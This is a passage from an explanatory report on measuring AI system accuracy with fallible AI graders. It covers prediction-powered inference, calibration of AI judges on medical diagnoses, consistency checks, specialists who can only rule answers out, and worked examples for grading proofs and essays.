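Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. However biased the grader is, the estimate is right on average if the experts mark a random sample correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the method needs both sets of marks because the experts' sample is too small to give a precise estimate by itself, and the grader's marks contain its biases, such as AI judges' tendency to avoid extreme categories.

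The correction saves expert labels only if the grader's verdicts are closely related to the experts'. If r is the correlation between them, Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail verdicts, even the best unbiased correction makes each expert label worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. With a correlation of 0.6, experts would have to mark at least 640 answers instead of 1,000. When the correlation is low, the simple formula above can be less precise than the experts' marks alone, so the best version gives the grader's marks less weight.

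The same paper, which also proved that a fallible key can reverse a ranking, shows that a correction can at most halve the number of expert labels needed at the frontier. This limit applies when the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system's answers, because r² then cannot exceed one half. A test that would need 1,000 expert labels still needs about 500, even with unlimited verdicts from the grader.

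To see where the limit comes from, suppose the system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the grader judges 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The saving depends on which 10 answers the grader misjudges.

| The grader's 10 mistakes | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| It fails 10 correct answers | about 560 |
| It fails 5 correct answers and passes 5 wrong ones | about 800 |
| It passes all 10 wrong answers | 1,000 |

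Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and 90 percent of the grader's verdicts are right. In the best case, the grader fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, and experts still have to find out how many of those 20 failures are false alarms. In the worst case, it passes every answer, which gives no information about the system.

The theorem assumes that marking an answer is about as hard as producing one. If marking is easier, the grader could save more expert labels. One that makes half as many mistakes as the system could cut the number needed to a quarter, and one that makes a tenth as many could cut it to a twentieth. The theorem also assumes that experts mark a uniformly random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of questions might save more, but in the paper's experiments with leading models, adding the grader's marks to such a scheme still rarely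 saved more than half the labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to tests that use the results so far to choose which models to compare next. Most earlier methods required testers to fix the sampling scheme in advance.

In practice, the savings were usually below the theoretical limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for several judges on the MMLU exam. It exceeded half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, GPT-4's verdicts sometimes saved nearly half the labels but never reached half. Letting a judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat, but the saving stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

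For out-of-range work, the correction has two further weaknesses. It adjusts the average for a whole batch without showing which marks were wrong. If 1 percent of the answers are outstanding, a random sample of 500 contains about five of them, too few to show much about how the grader treats them. The correction also assumes the experts are right, so if they underrate brilliant answers, it adjusts the grader's average to match their mistake.

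### What calibration can and cannot repair

Calibration corrects a grader's individual scores by using expert marks to translate its scale into the experts'. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tried this with three AI judges that scored diagnoses of patients in South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists had scored 330 of the diagnoses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and patient safety. The AI judges gave lower scores than the panels and rarely gave a 5.

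The researchers fitted a curve that converts each AI judge's scores to the panels' scale and never falls as the score rises. For example, if the panels give an average of 3.6 to diagnoses that a judge scores 3, each 3 becomes 3.6. On diagnoses left out of the fitting, this removed most of the AI judges' harshness. But their ranking of the diagnoses agreed with the panels' ranking no better than before, because the curve cannot lift a better diagnosis above a worse one that the judge scored higher.

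Averaging the judges' scores did not remove their shared errors either. In eight cases, a panel considered a diagnosis risky but at least one AI judge scored it three or more points safer. A majority of the judges made the same mistake in five of the eight. The AI judges may still have been safer than other doctors. Their combined scores contained such errors for 4.2 percent of the risky diagnoses, compared with 16.7 percent for a second set of specialist panels, although those panels scored only 30 diagnoses. In one of the eight cases, the original panel was wrong to mark a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which the diagnosis included.

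Calibration could not help grade a diagnosis better than the panel's, because both the specialists and the AI judges used the panel's diagnosis as the reference answer.

The study also shows that a reference can be wrong. At an earlier stage, the AI judges used the ward doctors' diagnoses as the reference. Specialist panels reviewed 300 cases and disagreed with the ward doctors in 137. The researchers had picked more than half of these 300 cases because the AI models scored poorly against the ward diagnoses, so 137 in 300 is not the ward doctors' error rate. But the panels disagreed with the ward doctors more often where the models' scores were lower. A low score can therefore be a reason to check the reference.

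### Looking for contradictions

Even when nobody knows the right mark, a contradiction shows that at least one mark is wrong. A grader has made a mistake if it prefers essay A to B, B to C and C to A, or if it passes a program but fails the same program after someone renames the variables. Contradictions set a minimum for the error rate. If renaming the variables changes the verdict on 12 percent of programs, one of the two verdicts on each of those programs must be wrong, so at least 6 percent of all the verdicts are wrong.

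A more demanding check is to damage the work on purpose and see whether the grader gives it a lower mark. Even if nobody knows how good an extraordinary proof is, deleting a step it needs makes it worse. The examples don't have to include work of the same quality, so a developer can use this check on the best work available.

People can use contradictions to catch errors by a model that knows more than they do. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. These successes were too rare to make the participants more accurate than the model overall.

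Consistency checks can miss a grader that is consistently wrong, such as one that always prefers the longer essay. Comparing several graders with each other helps only if they have different faults. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five AI judges of a program that coaches dental hygiene students. One judge reported invented facts in the program's answers where the other four found none. The researchers use the comparison only to decide which judges are worth showing to experts, and no expert has yet graded the program's answers.

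### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but each expert may still be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's illness may be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

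Each question has K possible answers, one of them correct, and a specialist for each answer. A randomly chosen specialist states whether the answer in their own field is correct. When the specialist says no, a correct AI answer can't be the one ruled out, while a wrong one is ruled out with a probability of 1 in K − 1. Multiplying the share of AI answers that specialists rule out by K − 1 therefore gives the error rate:

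accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share ruled out

If these questions have four options each and specialists rule out the AI's answer on 8 percent of the questions, the AI's error rate is about 24 percent and its accuracy about 76 percent.

A "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. Matching the precision of n full answers takes

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

verdicts of "no". At 76 percent accuracy with four options, about 3,600 of them replace 1,000 full answers. With ten options, it takes about 11,500. This can still be worthwhile if nobody can supply the full answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide a program that designs AI agents, and the agents improved.

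The method works only if the list contains the correct answer and the specialists make no mistakes. With four options, every correct AI answer that a specialist wrongly rules out counts as three errors. The list may also omit answers that go beyond the examples. If an AI system proposes a disease that nobody listed, no specialist is assigned to rule it out, so the formula would give the diagnosis full credit whether it was brilliant or absurd.

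### Testing a grader of research proofs

Suppose a mathematics institute wants to use a grader to decide which of 2,000 AI-written proofs deserve its members' time. It could first take research proofs that specialists have confirmed and damage copies of them by reversing an inequality or leaving out a necessary case. The share of damaged copies that the grader accepts shows how often it misses errors at this level. Natural errors may be subtler, so the grader probably misses them more often than this test suggests.

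A test on harder material than the grader's training set would also help identify poor graders. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides one for graders trained on easier problems. It contains leading AI models' solutions to recent olympiad and Putnam problems, with every step marked by PhD-level mathematicians. A grader that does badly on this test has little chance of grading research proofs well, though one that does well could still fail on them.

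The institute should spend most of its experts' time on a random sample of the 2,000 proofs, because only these have the same kinds of errors as the work the grader will be used on. Suppose the grader accepts 1,500 of them, and specialists read 60 of those and find that all 60 are correct. The error rate among the accepted proofs is then probably below 5 percent, because if it were 5 percent, fewer than 1 in 20 samples of that size would be free of errors. The specialists should also read some of the 500 rejected proofs to look for correct ones that the grader rejected for being unconventional.

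Combining these verdicts with the grader's would give a more precise estimate of how many of the 2,000 proofs are correct. This could reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, because finding an error in a proof is often easier than writing the proof. If a proof spans several fields, specialists could each check the part they understand. One confirmed error is enough to reject the proof, but the parts may not fit together even if specialists approve each one. Sandwiching would be useful mainly for theorems with formal proofs, where a proof checker can replace the experts.

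### Testing a grader of student essays

A school has no proof checker for essays, and its experts' marks are opinions, so the most useful test is to withhold the best essays from training. The school could train the grader on essays marked below 70 out of 100 and test it on those marked 70 or above.

A school should not use the same mark both to select a top essay and to test the grader on it. Because of regression toward the mean, even a perfect grader would then seem too harsh. One examiner should select the top essays, and at least two others should mark them without seeing the first mark. The school can then check whether the grader ranks these essays as the new examiners do, which the grader's agreement rate on all essays would not show.

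Consistency checks can show what the grader rewards. A teacher could rewrite an excellent essay in plainer words without changing the argument, and the mark should hardly change unless the school assesses vocabulary. If the teacher instead replaces the argument with a weak one in equally elegant prose, the mark should fall. This second check depends on the teacher judging correctly that the new argument is weaker.

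The other methods are less suitable. A sample of examiners' marks can correct the school's average, but it won't identify the pupil whose brilliant essay got a 65. Specialists can't rule out options, because an essay question has no fixed list of answers. Sandwiching could show whether a grader trained by new teachers marks like senior examiners, which is useful if the school has few senior examiners. If the grader ranks the top essays less reliably than another examiner would, examiners should mark those essays themselves. To find them without relying on the grader's marks, examiners would have to look at every script.
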